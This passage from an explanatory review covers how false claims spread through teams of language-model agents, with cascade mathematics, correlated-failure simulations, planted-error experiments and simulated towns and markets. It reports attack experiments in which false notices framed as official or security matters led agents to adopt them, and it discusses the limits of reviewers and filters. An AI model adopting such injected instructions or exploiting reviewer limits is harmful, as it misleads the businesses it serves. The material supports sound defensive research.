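The first term is the probability that the agent already held the claim and kept it, and the second is the probability that it newly adopted the claim. If δ is 0.3 and the ordering agent holds the claim with probability 0.2, its probability in the next round is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0975 = 0.218.

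The brackets make this hard to solve for a whole team, but the equation becomes much simpler early in a cascade, when every sᵢ is small. The factor 1 − sᵢ(t) is then close to 1, and adding up the separate chances gives almost the same answer as multiplying the brackets. For example, if both forecasters hold the claim with probability 0.02, the exact value of fᵢ is 0.003996 and the sum is 0.004. With these two approximations, the rule becomes

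sᵢ(t+1) ≈ (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + β × (the sum of s(t) over the agents that i reads).

Let A be the communication graph written as a grid of numbers, with a 1 in row i and column j if agent i reads agent j's output, and a 0 otherwise. The rules for all the agents then fit on one line:

s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t),

where s(t) is the list of all the agents' probabilities and I is the grid that leaves a list unchanged. Each round multiplies the list by the same grid. In the long run, the fastest-growing pattern changes by a factor of 1 − δ + βρ(A) per round, where ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the graph. The error grows if this factor is above 1, which means

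βρ(A) > δ.

The spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how strongly a graph amplifies whatever circulates in it. For simple graphs, it can be worked out by hand. Each agent starts with the number 1, and at each step its number becomes the sum of the previous numbers of the agents it reads. Over many steps, the average factor by which the numbers grow per step approaches ρ(A).

If six agents all read each other, each one reads five others, so every number is multiplied by five at each step and ρ(A) is 5. In a two-way star, a hub exchanges messages with five agents that don't contact each other. After one step the hub's number is 5 and the others are still 1, and after two steps all six are 5. The numbers grow fivefold every two steps, so ρ(A) is √5, or about 2.24. In a one-way chain, the first agent reads nobody, so its number becomes 0 after one step. One more number along the chain becomes 0 at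 each step after that, until all six are 0 after six steps, so ρ(A) is 0.

With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, these graphs give the following results.

| Graph of six agents | ρ(A) | βρ(A), compared with δ = 0.3 | Long-run factor per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-all | 5 | 0.5, growth | 1.20 |
| Two-way star | 2.24 | 0.22, decay | 0.92 |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0, decay | 0.70 |

An error can grow without taking over the team. In the all-to-all team, the full update rule settles at a coverage of about 36%, because adoption slows as fewer agents remain to mislead. The error can also die out by chance, which a calculation with averages doesn't show. If one agent starts with the false claim, there is a 30% chance that it drops the claim in the first round and a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of the other five adopts it, so about 18% of runs would end after one round.

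An error can also do harm before it dies out. If the hub of the star starts with the error, the expected number of agents holding it rises from 1 to 1.2 after one round and doesn't fall below 1 until the fourth. An agent that places orders could have spent the money by then. If an outer agent starts with the error instead, the expected number falls to 0.8 after one round. The growth condition doesn't depend on where the error starts.

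Xie and colleagues also tried another adoption formula, fᵢ = 1 − e^(−β × sum), which treats exposure as building up continuously within a round. The two formulas are nearly equal when exposure is weak, so they lead to the same growth condition, but they differ when exposure is strong. If β is 1 and an agent reads one neighbour that certainly holds the false claim, the original formula makes adoption certain, while the alternative gives a 63% probability. This 63% limit probably explains why the alternative had more than twenty times the squared error of the original when they fitted both to a one-way chain.

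### Why the condition fails for one-way chains

Xie and colleagues fitted a β of 0.92 to their one-way chain. At that value, with six agents and one attempt per link, an error must cross five links to reach the last agent, which happens with probability 0.92⁵, or about 66%. In the growth condition, βρ(A) is still 0, and would be even if β were 1. In the lamp company's team, which has only two links, the error would reach the payment agent about 85% of the time.

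The condition correctly predicts that a false claim will eventually disappear from a one-way chain if δ is above zero. The chain has no loops, so an agent that drops the claim can't get it back from the agents it misled. But the lamp company's agents each act once, and the payment isn't returned if the payment agent later drops the claim. The company therefore needs to know whether the error reaches the last agent at all.

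The same problem affects every graph without loops. If one agent sends a false instruction to a thousand workers and never reads their replies, ρ(A) is 0, yet with β = 0.92 about 920 workers would adopt the instruction. For such graphs it is better to calculate the chance that a false instruction reaches each agent, by multiplying the probabilities along each route and combining the routes.

Xie and colleagues are cautious about using the condition as a forecast, even for graphs with loops. They define a risk score, βρ(A)/δ, but describe it as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk, and note that it becomes unreliable when δ is close to zero.

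### A shared trigger and a limited reviewer

None of these rules covers common-cause failure. To model it, Nagaraj and Lee borrow a method that banks use to estimate how many borrowers might default at once. In their simulation, a fleet of customer-service agents handles sessions, and session i has the score

√r × F + √(1 − r) × εᵢ.

F is a random number that all the sessions share, and εᵢ is a random number for session i alone. Both follow a standard bell curve. An attack triggers harmful behaviour in a session if the session's score is in the lowest 3% of possible outcomes. The constant r determines how much the sessions have in common, and the simulation sets it to 0.55.

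On average 3% of sessions are triggered, but they are very unevenly spread. The formula gives a trigger rate of about 0.25% when F is 0, a typical value, and about 28% when F is −2. F is −2 or lower only about one time in 44, so a fleet could look safe for a long time before a large share of its sessions are triggered at once. This can happen without any agent sending a message to another.

A triggered session is also more harmful. The chance of a financially harmful action rises from 0.4% to 18% at each step, which raises the chance of at least one such action in a twelve-step session from about 5% to 91%. The share of the damage that the company can recover falls from 85% to 25%, and each action reaches 2.5 times as far.

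The main safeguard is a reviewer with limited capacity, who checks the most suspicious-looking actions and blocks 90% of the harmful ones among them. A reviewer who can check ten actions would block nine out of ten harmful ones, but still only nine if a hundred arrived at once. The safeguard is therefore least effective when a shared trigger sets off many harmful actions together, which is when it is most needed. The model may also overestimate the reviewer's effectiveness, because it keeps the 90% success rate constant under pressure.

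Nagaraj and Lee ran this model as a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing new random numbers for each of 500,000 sessions. Without safeguards, the average loss was $1,775 per session. Multiplying the average probability, severity and reach, as though these were unrelated, gave $838. The loss exceeded $373,000 in one session in a thousand, and 98% of the worst 1% of sessions were triggered.

They then compared fleets of different sizes by the reserve per agent that would cover recoverable losses 99% of the time. A single agent needed $2,245. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, the figure fell to $153 per agent because high and low losses largely offset each other. In a fleet of 256 agents sharing one underlying model, it fell only to $782, about five times the figure for independent agents.

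Adding review capacity reduced the 99th-percentile loss with diminishing returns, from $4,056 per unit of capacity for the first additions to $589 for the last. Review alone couldn't eliminate the worst events, which were large, irreversible transfers. Even the best review left about 660 of these per million sessions.

Raising r from 0.55 to 0.80 made more sessions fail together, but it left the average trigger rate at 3% and broke none of the limits that Nagaraj and Lee had set for individual sessions. A tester who examined sessions one at a time would therefore see no difference between a fleet whose failures are scattered and one whose failures happen all at once.

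Nagaraj and Lee chose the 3% trigger rate, the value of r, the harm probabilities, the recoverable shares, the reviewer's success rate and the dollar amounts to illustrate the mechanism. They did not estimate any of the simulation's inputs from a real deployment, so the fivefold difference between the two fleets isn't a forecast for any actual company. Whatever the numbers, adding agents averages out separate accidents but not an accident that the agents share.

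To verify that pattern, suppose each agent causes an average harm of 0.15 in ordinary conditions, and a shared shock adds 1 to every agent's harm in 3% of periods. In a very large fleet, the average harm per agent is 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18. But the worst 5% of periods contain all the shocks, so the average harm in those periods is 0.15 + 0.03/0.05 = 0.75, however many more agents join the fleet. The paper's simulation of 2,048 agents gave 0.752. This match confirms the algebra, but it can't show that real agents have shocks of this kind.

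Nagaraj and Lee's strongest policy claim is that detection can't reduce irreversible harm, so only prevention will work. They explicitly assume in their proof that reviewers can't intercept an irreversible action. In their Monte Carlo model, however, reviewers can block irreversible transfers, and more review reduced them, though not to zero. Whether the claim holds for the lamp company depends on whether a person sees a payment before or after it leaves the bank.

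### Agents that reason, paraphrase and change their contacts

The models of how false claims spread assume fixed probabilities, usually independent attempts, and a single claim that does not change as it is passed on. Language models can break all of these assumptions.

An agent that reasons doesn't accept every false claim with the same probability. It might accept the forecast of 4,000 lamps only when it has no sales records to check it against. A model that uses an average acceptance probability, β, can therefore be badly wrong about how many false claims spread. Suppose β averages 0.5 and a claim must pass through five links. If every claim has a 50% chance at each link, about 3% of claims reach the end. But if half of all false claims are plausible enough that every agent accepts them, and the rest are so odd that no agent does, the average is still 0.5 and 50% of claims reach the end.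 Agents that run on the same model or see the same evidence are likely to be closer to the second case.

The probabilities can also change during a run. Xie and colleagues argue that correction gets harder as agents build more work on an error, because a late correction conflicts with a series of plans and documents that agree with each other. δ would then fall over time, but their formula keeps it constant.

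Nagaraj and Lee examine what happens if agents defer to each other more under stress. In this version, each agent's harm is its own contribution, averaging 0.15, plus a fraction of the average harm of its peers. The fleet's average harm is about 0.17 (0.15/0.9) when that fraction is 0.1, and about 0.38 (0.15/0.4) when it rises to 0.6. If the rise happens in 3% of periods, the fleet has unusually bad periods that adding more agents can't average out, even if every agent uses a different model and no shared shock harms them directly. But the rise under stress is a conjecture that, according to the paper, no experiment has tested.

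Nagaraj and Lee cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) that gives some evidence of how much agents defer in ordinary conditions. Hansen and Lee gave language models a trading task that researchers had previously given to finance professionals. The models followed their own private information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Agents explicitly instructed to maximise profit were more willing to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable. The probability of adoption can therefore change with an agent's instructions, so a company may have to measure it again after rewriting them.

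Assuming that attempts are independent can give the wrong probability when an agent hears the same claim twice. With β = 0.1, two neighbours that both hold the claim have a 19% chance of passing it on (1 − 0.9²). If the agent notices that both copied the claim from the same report, the second message adds nothing and the chance should stay near 10%. If it treats the two messages as separate confirmations, the chance could be far above 19%. *Impact of directionality and correlation on contagion* calls spread with independent exposures simple contagion, and spread that depends on a critical number of exposures complex contagion. Watts's threshold rule describes complex contagion, but it also can't distinguish two independent sources from two copies of one source.

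The β–δ model has a similar problem with repetition over time. It gives each neighbour a new attempt in every round, so with a β of 0.1, one neighbour has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten rounds. An agent that has checked the sales records and rejected the forecast will probably reject it again, in which case the model exaggerates the spread. But an agent with a crowded context may lose track of its earlier check, which would make repeated attempts more realistic.

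When agents paraphrase each other, it is unclear what a cascade model should count. "Sales will reach 4,000" can become "demand is very strong" in the next message and "clear more warehouse space" in the one after that. The last message no longer contains the number but still depends on it. Xie and colleagues define adoption in a way that covers this case, but their main calibration didn't test it. They planted a random codeword and counted an agent as affected only if its output contained the exact string. The codeword was also meaningless, so agents had no factual reason to reject it.

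The model fit meaningful messages less well than codewords. Its typical error was about 3 to 7 percentage points of coverage for codewords, depending on the graph, and about 17 points for records of simulated attacks that contained concrete false instructions. The attack runs also differed in other ways, such as the order in which agents acted, so paraphrasing may explain only part of the gap.

The growth condition assumes a fixed communication graph. Xie and colleagues defend this by arguing that companies often commit to a particular framework and its pattern of connections. Agents that can choose whom to contact may change the graph during a task. They remove links and slow the error's spread if they stop reading messages from an agent that has made mistakes, but they create a hub if they all turn to the most confident agent for advice.

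A single new link can change the model's prediction from decay to growth. Suppose the last agent in a six-agent chain asks the first one to confirm the forecast, and the first agent reads the message. The chain is now a loop, and ρ(A) rises from 0 to 1, which is enough for growth when β = 0.92 and δ = 0.3. A shared folder can also create the link. If the last agent saves its order there and the forecasting agent reads it the following month, the forecasting agent may take the forecast of 4,000 as evidence of past demand.

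## Experiments that plant an error in a team of agents

The models in the last section need values for β and δ, which researchers can get only by observing real agents. Suitable mistakes are rare, so researchers plant one. They fix a task and a communication graph, insert one false claim at a chosen point, and record which agents adopt it.

Like counterfactual runs, experiments that plant an error need clean runs for comparison, because agents sometimes change their answers by chance. The effect of the planted error is the share of runs with the error that go wrong minus the share of clean runs that do.

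*Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) bases its measurements on this comparison. Its agents, which ran on Qwen and Gemma models, made yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a hospital would readmit a patient. The researchers replaced some answers with biased ones, compared later decisions with those in a clean run, and counted switches towards the planted answer separately from switches away from it. For example, if 12 decisions in 100 switch towards it and 9 switch away, the error has changed 21 decisions but produced a net adoption of only 3. Some models followed the planted bias, but others became unstable without following it or moved against it, and a tester who counted only changed decisions would have mistaken those results for spread too.

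The tester also has to choose whether to put the claim in an agent's system instructions, which are the standing instructions a developer gives it, or in a message the agent receives from elsewhere. Models generally give system instructions much more weight, so the choice can determine the result.

### A false notice in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues tested six popular frameworks for building teams of agents. LangChain and MetaGPT arranged the agents in a chain, LangGraph and CrewAI in a star around a hub, and AutoGen and CAMEL in a group where every agent reads everything. The planted error was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the error by the end of every run. In LangChain, an average of 89% of agents had adopted it.

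The layouts differed mainly in how fast the notice spread. In the chains, it advanced one agent at a time. In the stars, adoption jumped as soon as the hub passed the notice to its workers, and in the all-to-all groups, nearly every agent had it within three message steps. Including a reviewer in some teams did not reliably stop the spread.

These numbers are less alarming than they look. The teams had only three or four agents, so full adoption means that two or three others accepted the notice. More importantly, the researchers had put the notice in the first agent's system instructions, which gave that agent every reason to treat it as true. The others received it from another agent, which stated it as a fact about the project.

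In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim through an ordinary message, as an outside attacker might. They used three kinds of task (data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge) and ran each combination of framework, task and message style 60 times. A plainly stated claim usually reached the final result in 0% to 12% of runs. The one large exception was MetaGPT on mathematics, at 47%. When they made the claim seem credible by presenting it as official or as a security matter, it reached the final result in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks, and in 32% to 52% in CrewAI.

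The two experiments measure slightly different things, since one counts agents and the other final results. Still, the same frameworks went from almost never failing to almost always failing because of how a claim was presented. So a team has no single β, and the 100% figure does not estimate how far a typical error spreads.

It's hard to say where the lamp forecast would fall between these extremes. Nobody has worded it to deceive, but the ordering agent may accept it just because it comes from the agent whose job is to supply forecasts and is in the expected format.

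### Where the error starts and when someone corrects it

Xie and colleagues also varied which agent held the false notice in the two star-shaped teams. The infection rate was 100% in both teams when the hub held it, but 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI when a worker did. A worker's output goes only to the hub, so the notice can reach the other workers only if the hub adopts it and passes it on.

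The hub may not fully explain the low figures. In a team of four, one affected agent is already 25% of the team. If the rates are shares of agents, either the researchers didn't count the starting worker or that worker often didn't express the claim. LangGraph's supervisor activates one worker at a time, so in some runs the affected worker may never have had a turn.

The timing result shows that a late correction leaves more to clean up, which matters if the lamp company has already signed a contract, but it doesn't show that the team becomes harder to correct. The team had accumulated an average of 1.0 "polluted rounds" when a correction came at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. Xie and colleagues call this consensus inertia and describe it as growing resistance to correction. But polluted rounds are the erroneous material that the team produced before anyone intervened, so they would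 pile up over time even if every agent dropped the claim as soon as it heard the correction. To show resistance, the researchers would have needed to compare how often early and late corrections succeed.

### What the fitted curves can predict

To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues ran teams of five agents for five rounds, 20 times for each layout. A computer then searched for the pair of values whose curve came closest to the average adoption they had observed. (These were the runs with the meaningless codeword.)

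| Layout | β | δ | Final adoption in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way star | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some two-way links | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| All-to-all | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The curves match the observations closely, but each was fitted to only four points using two adjustable parameters. The paper reports no test of whether parameters fitted to one set of runs can predict another. It also applies the analysis to the attack experiment, but fits new parameters to those runs.

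β is meant to describe how easily agents accept a claim, while the communication graph describes who hears it. Yet β is two and a half times as high in the chain as in the all-to-all team, and the paper mentions no difference between these runs except the layout. So β seems to include some effect of the layout that the model doesn't represent. A company that measured β in a chain could not safely use it to predict what would happen if it let all the agents read each other.

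The growth condition, βρ(A) > δ, has a different problem that makes it a poor guide to choosing a layout. With δ this close to zero, almost any graph with feedback meets it. Two agents that read each other have a ρ(A) of 1, so if δ is 0.025, the condition predicts growth for any β above 0.025. In the attack experiment, the fitted values put both star-shaped teams, CrewAI and LangGraph, far above the threshold, but the false claim reached the final result in 42% of CrewAI's runs and nearly all of LangGraph's. It also reached the final result in 92% of runs with the one-way chain, which is always below the threshold.

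### Checking claims, and the price of it

Xie and colleagues then tried to stop the spread with a program that sits between the agents. It splits each message into separate claims, compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed, and sends contradicted ones back to the agent that wrote them for correction. The program has three versions, which differ in how they treat claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts. The fast version passes them on with a warning, the balanced version looks up those that come from hubs, and the strict version looks up all of them.

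The main comparison was with self-reflection, in which each agent rereads its own message before sending it. The researchers also adapted two existing defences: AGrail, which blocks whole messages that look unsafe, and a control-flow guard, which restricts the order in which agents may act. Resource use below is given per safe completion, a run that produces a usable result without the false claim. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write.

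| Defence | Runs without the false claim in the result | Safe completions | Tokens per safe completion | Seconds per safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Claim checking, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim checking, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim checking, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
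| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

Claim checking therefore used about 1.7 to 4.5 times as many tokens as self-reflection. The version that used the fewest tokens provided most of the benefit, and moving from the balanced version to the strict one nearly doubled token use while adding one or two percentage points. AGrail and the control-flow guard kept the false claim out of most results, but largely by preventing the team from finishing its work.

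The 32% for self-reflection averages very different results. Between 73% and 100% of runs, depending on the framework, stayed free of the planted error when the claim was stated plainly, but only 1% to 19% did when it was framed to seem credible. An agent that already believes a claim will probably still believe it on a second reading.

Detecting false claims without blocking or correcting them barely helped. A lamp company would be doing this if it flagged the order for 4,000 in a log but let the payment agent carry on. With only the checks running, 3.1% of runs stayed clean, compared with 2.2% with no defence. The checks also raised token use from about 7,400 to 35,000.

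The LangGraph results suggest that if only some agents can be checked, the hub should be one of them. Against claims framed as official, 58% of runs stayed clean with the fast version and 86% with the balanced one, which adds checks on the hub. Checking every agent brought no further gain. But even the strict version kept only 77% of LangGraph's runs clean when the claim looked like a security matter. The researchers themselves had also built the reference material for the checks, so the results don't cover cases like the clerk's typing error, where the records are wrong.

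### Whether a hub contains errors or spreads them

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), mostly from Google and MIT, concluded in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that a central coordinator limits the spread of errors. (This is a different Kim from the one whose study compared the mistakes of 350 models.) Their finding seems to contradict the planted-error experiments, which make hubs look dangerous. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and layout, and examined errors that arose naturally instead of planting them. They report an "error amplification" of 17.2 for agents that work independently, 7.8 for agents that debate as equals, and 4.4 for agents under a coordinator.

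The first figure, 17, is an estimate, from records of the runs, of the extra computation that coordination failures cause. It can't be a ratio of wrong answers, because a single agent failed 53% of the tasks and no team could fail even twice as often. Kim and colleagues put the ratio for failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates were 46.6% for a single agent, 37.0% for independent teams and 46.3% for coordinated ones, so independent teams failed 1.18 times as often as a single agent and coordinated teams 1.01 times. Once the researchers controlled for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, error amplification by itself had no significant effect on performance.

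The independent teams are also a strange baseline for a study of how errors spread, because their agents never read each other's work and so can't pass errors to one another. A final step joins their answers without comparing them. The comparison with these teams therefore mostly shows that checking the work helps. The checking doesn't require a hub, since the debating teams had none and succeeded 47.7% of the time, slightly more often than the coordinated teams.

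A hub that checks its workers can still be worth having. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models the hub as a filter that catches each worker's error with a fixed probability. Suppose three forecasting agents each cover one region, each is wrong 10% of the time, and one wrong region makes the total wrong. Without a filter, the total is wrong 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). A hub that catches three-quarters of the errors cuts this to about 7%.

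The model leaves out the hub's own mistakes. If the hub also garbles 5% of the totals, the failure rate rises to about 12%, still far below the 27% without a hub. The hub would have to garble about 21% of the totals before the company was better off without it. So a hub can reduce accidents overall even though its own errors reach everyone. The odds are very different if an attacker can target the hub every time.

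The two sides differ largely because they start the error in different places. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence for filtering. Huang and colleagues made one agent faulty in each of six systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat teams and 23.7% in linear ones. They attribute the hierarchical teams' resilience to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the same answer. But the faulty agent in those teams was always a worker, never the judge or critic at the end, so the experiment can't show what happens when the higher-level agent is faulty.

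Later work on other models supports the earlier finding about hubs. In star-shaped teams, Chataigner and colleagues found that replacing the central agent's answers had larger effects than replacing those of an agent at the edge. The earlier experiment changed the agent's system instructions, but this one changed only what the agent sent, so the hub's influence doesn't depend on altered instructions. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) likewise found the largest cascades in networks with a few highly connected hubs, and the smallest in rings.

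*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an error may stay local if the coordinator checks its workers against independent evidence, but becomes global if the coordinator broadcasts one corrupted premise to all of them. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the value of a second source of evidence by delaying, dropping or damaging messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs. Flat teams still completed 53.0% of their tasks, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones.

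Nearly all of that gap came from the step where an agent hands its results to the agent that checks them or makes the decision. When that message never arrived, flat teams succeeded about 66 percentage points more often, because the evidence could still get through by another route. For faults at earlier steps, the difference was less than one percentage point. Switching to a flat layout fixed 19% to 27% of the failed cases, while switching to another model fixed less than 5%.

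Hierarchical teams performed best in one of these experiments, where the judge had several answers to compare, and tied for worst in the other, where the checker depended on a single delivery. If the lamp company puts a manager agent in charge of purchasing, it should let that agent read the sales records directly and compare them with the forecasting agent's summary.

### Why experiments disagree about the safest layout

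Studies disagree about the effect of densely connected teams as well as hubs. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes an experiment on 500 questions that a team had originally answered correctly. The researchers instructed one agent to answer wrongly and removed links step by step, from a fully connected team down to a chain. The wrong agent changed the final answer most often in the fully connected team, and the chain reduced the effect by up to 19%. Chataigner and colleagues found instead that chains and rings diverged more from their clean runs than densely connected teams did.

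An extra link between agents gives an error another way to spread, but it also gives the receiving agent another source to check the error against. Which effect is stronger depends on the experiment. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, planted a false report among six copies of grok-4.3 and allowed only agents that had accepted it to send anything on. No agent received a correct answer from a neighbour, so extra links could only spread the error. The first agent misled an average of 0.67 others when each agent had two neighbours, 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five.

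A third of the exposed neighbours accepted the false report in every layout, but this is weak evidence of how gullible the model is. Each agent had private information with a stated reliability, and the false report had a stated reliability of 80%. Two of the six agents had private information rated below 80%, and the model followed the ratings in all 420 decisions. Niu and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of instruction-following.

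In the fully connected teams of Chataigner and colleagues, by contrast, agents read the planted answer alongside answers from agents the researchers had not tampered with. The agent that gave the planted answer went back to answering normally afterwards, so the team had a chance to recover that it would not have had with an agent instructed to be wrong. These differences may explain why the two experiments rank chains and dense teams in opposite orders, but no experiment has yet varied them one at a time.

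The task can also change how the layouts rank. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) compared how often teams with different layouts carried out harmful tasks. In one set of tests, the star was the riskiest layout at 31%, against 16% for the chain and 7% for the mesh. In another set, which involved writing code, the chain was the riskiest at 42.5% and the star was the safest at 17.5%.

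### Newer models

A more capable model does not necessarily recover from a planted error. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted five kinds of fault in a chain of arithmetic steps and tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. All three models recovered every time a tool failed, because they did the calculation themselves. None recovered from corrupted context, and retrying didn't help because the corrupted information was still there. With vague instructions, Sonnet worked out what to do about a third of the time and Opus 10% of the time.

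An error at the first stage spoiled an average of 0.9 later stages in a three-stage chain and 4.7 in a seven-stage one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this growth is partly due to the task itself, because each sum uses the previous result. When they recast the same sums as a loan application, recovery from tool failures fell to 70%, and the team still never recovered from corrupted context.

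*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that larger models make cascades worse because their justifications are more persuasive, which leads other agents to defer to them more. It reports that large models reached near-total consensus with almost no correction, while small models stayed more independent.

Natural errors can behave differently from planted ones. Kim and colleagues studied only natural errors and found that teams that checked their work through a coordinator or a debate had a factual error rate 22.7% lower on average than a single agent's, although they completed about the same share of tasks. Natural errors may be easy for the next agent to spot, whereas researchers can plant errors plausible enough to survive. Planting errors is therefore a good way to find out how a team fails, but it may overstate how often failures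 will occur.

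## Simulated workplaces, markets and towns of agents

Researchers put agents in a simulated workplace, market or town to see which faults the agents produce by themselves, without planted errors. Some of the resulting failures are cascades, some are common-cause failures, and many are coordination failures, in which the agents' choices fit together badly although no agent has picked up a fault from another. One example is the two advertising agents that both launched their campaigns.

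### How a simulated town works

In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 language-model agents in a simulated copy of the Lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal. Like most such simulations, it has an environment, agents, a clock and a set of measures.

The environment contains the rules and resources. The town has 762 places, most of them with priced menus, and money enters and leaves only through two recorded accounts, one for tourists and one for the government. Each agent has a wallet, a bank balance, a searchable memory and 19 possible actions, such as buying food, starting a shift or inviting someone to talk. Agents can perceive only what is within 80 metres. Some also own a business and can set its prices and wages.

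The town's clock moves forward an hour at a time, but its 100 agents wake and act at different moments within the hour, so one agent can respond to what another has just done without waiting for the next hour. The measures describe the town as a whole, such as total revenue, wages and wealth inequality. A simulation of the lamp company could measure error coverage.

### Written rules or language models

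An agent-based model is a simulation in which many actors follow specified rules and group behaviour emerges from their interaction. Traditionally, a programmer writes the rules, such as "raise the price by 5% if the shop sells out". Such rules need very little computing power to run.

Language-model agents need far more computation. Regmi and colleagues used 21.5 billion tokens for 2.44 million decisions, or about 8,800 tokens per decision. They planned 30 runs for each main condition but completed nine, partly because they moved to their own servers and chose longer runs rather than more runs.

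Language-model agents can do things that nobody wrote a rule for, such as misreading a message or forming an alliance, but nobody can look up why they did them. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) points out that researchers can only infer how such an agent changes its opinion from its behaviour, whereas older models of opinion use a written rule.

Whether the agents are realistic depends on whether they represent people or AI agents. They can be poor substitutes for people. Human households typically spend 20% to 50% of an unexpected payment, but the town's agents spent about 3% to 4%. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that groups of agents could reproduce the overall level of human cooperation without reproducing how individual people behave. If the agents represent AI agents, behaving unlike humans isn't an error, but the invented environment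 and the choice of model are open to question.

The lamp company could combine the two approaches by running its purchasing team on the real models and using written rules for thousands of customers who only need to buy lamps.

### A market that rewarded the fastest reply

Microsoft researchers built *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), an early environment in which both customers and businesses have their own agents. It simulated markets for restaurants and contractors with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. The customers' agents could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay.

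The main measure was consumer welfare, the total value customers got from their purchases minus the total price they paid. A purchase that met all of a customer's requirements was worth twice the average price of what they wanted, and any other purchase was worth nothing. If the dishes cost $20 on average, a customer who paid $18 gained $22, or lost $18 if the restaurant lacked the parking they had asked for.

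Every model tended to accept the first offer it received. Customers' agents chose the first of three offers 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market. In the least biased result, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. Welfare also fell when the number of search results rose from three to 100, by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

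This is a common-cause failure, because the customers' agents made the same mistake without talking to each other. Together they would reward businesses for answering quickly instead of cooking well. The experiments couldn't have shown a cascade from one purchase to the next, because agents didn't learn from earlier purchases. The models are several generations old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

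### A disturbance that didn't spread

Regmi and colleagues looked for something close to a cascade in the Nepalese town by changing one part of its economy and following the effects. They call the change a demand shock, but their main figures compare towns that had few tourists throughout with towns that had 12 times as many.

Business revenue was 4.62 times as high in the busy towns. About 1.5 times as many businesses made a sale, and each earned about 3.07 times as much. Total wages were 1.03 times as high, a difference that could easily be chance, so wages made up 20% of revenue in the busy towns, compared with 90% in the others. Owners changed the prices of about 0.3% of menu items in both kinds of town.

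The effect therefore stopped at the businesses. It might have gone further if the owners had used their powers more, but agents set a price only about 18 times in roughly 28,000 actions per run. The researchers can't tell how much of this was due to the agents' habits and how much to the design of the menus. The effects of a bad forecast at the lamp company could similarly stop spreading if the next agent rarely uses the tool that would pass them on.

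The length of the run also affected the findings. After two simulated weeks, the correlation between agents' starting and final wealth ranks was 0.964, where 1 would mean that the order hadn't changed. It fell to 0.832 after 12 weeks and to 0.752 in the only run that lasted 26 weeks. A two-week simulation would not show a cascade that takes two months to develop.

Replacing the Qwen model with gpt-oss-20b changed every outcome the researchers compared. Median wealth fell by 23%, and the failure rate of economic actions more than doubled. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, but with only six matched pairs of runs, a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

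The town did have one widespread failure. Between 94% and 97% of invitations to talk failed, mostly because of a limit on how many conversations an agent could join. Agents kept sending invitations even after receiving the same plain error message thousands of times. This was a common-cause failure, since the limit applied to every agent and they all tended to ignore it.

### Thirty agents with the same idea

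Anthropic's experiments from August 2026 include striking examples of agents acting alike. In an early attempt to have a group build a computer game, 30 agents started at the same time and each created a branch, a separate line of work in the shared code. Eighteen of them named their branch "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

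The same habit affected bigger decisions. When Anthropic asked a swarm to build impressive things, more than half the agents chose one of two projects: a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar problems, which they could have warned each other about. All of these are common-cause failures. The 18 agents used that name without being persuaded to, because the same model in the same situation tends to produce the same answer.

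A duplicate name is easy to fix, but identical behaviour can do more damage when agents share a limited resource. In another experiment, agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity. Without a way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and only 117 jobs were accepted.

The flood started from a common cause, since the agents independently chose the same tactic. It was also a coordination failure, because they would have got more done by taking turns. It would be a cascade too if some agents sent requests more often because others had blocked the queue. The totals can't show whether that happened, so a tester would need to check whether each agent's request rate rose after its earlier requests failed.

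### Sellers that agree without talking

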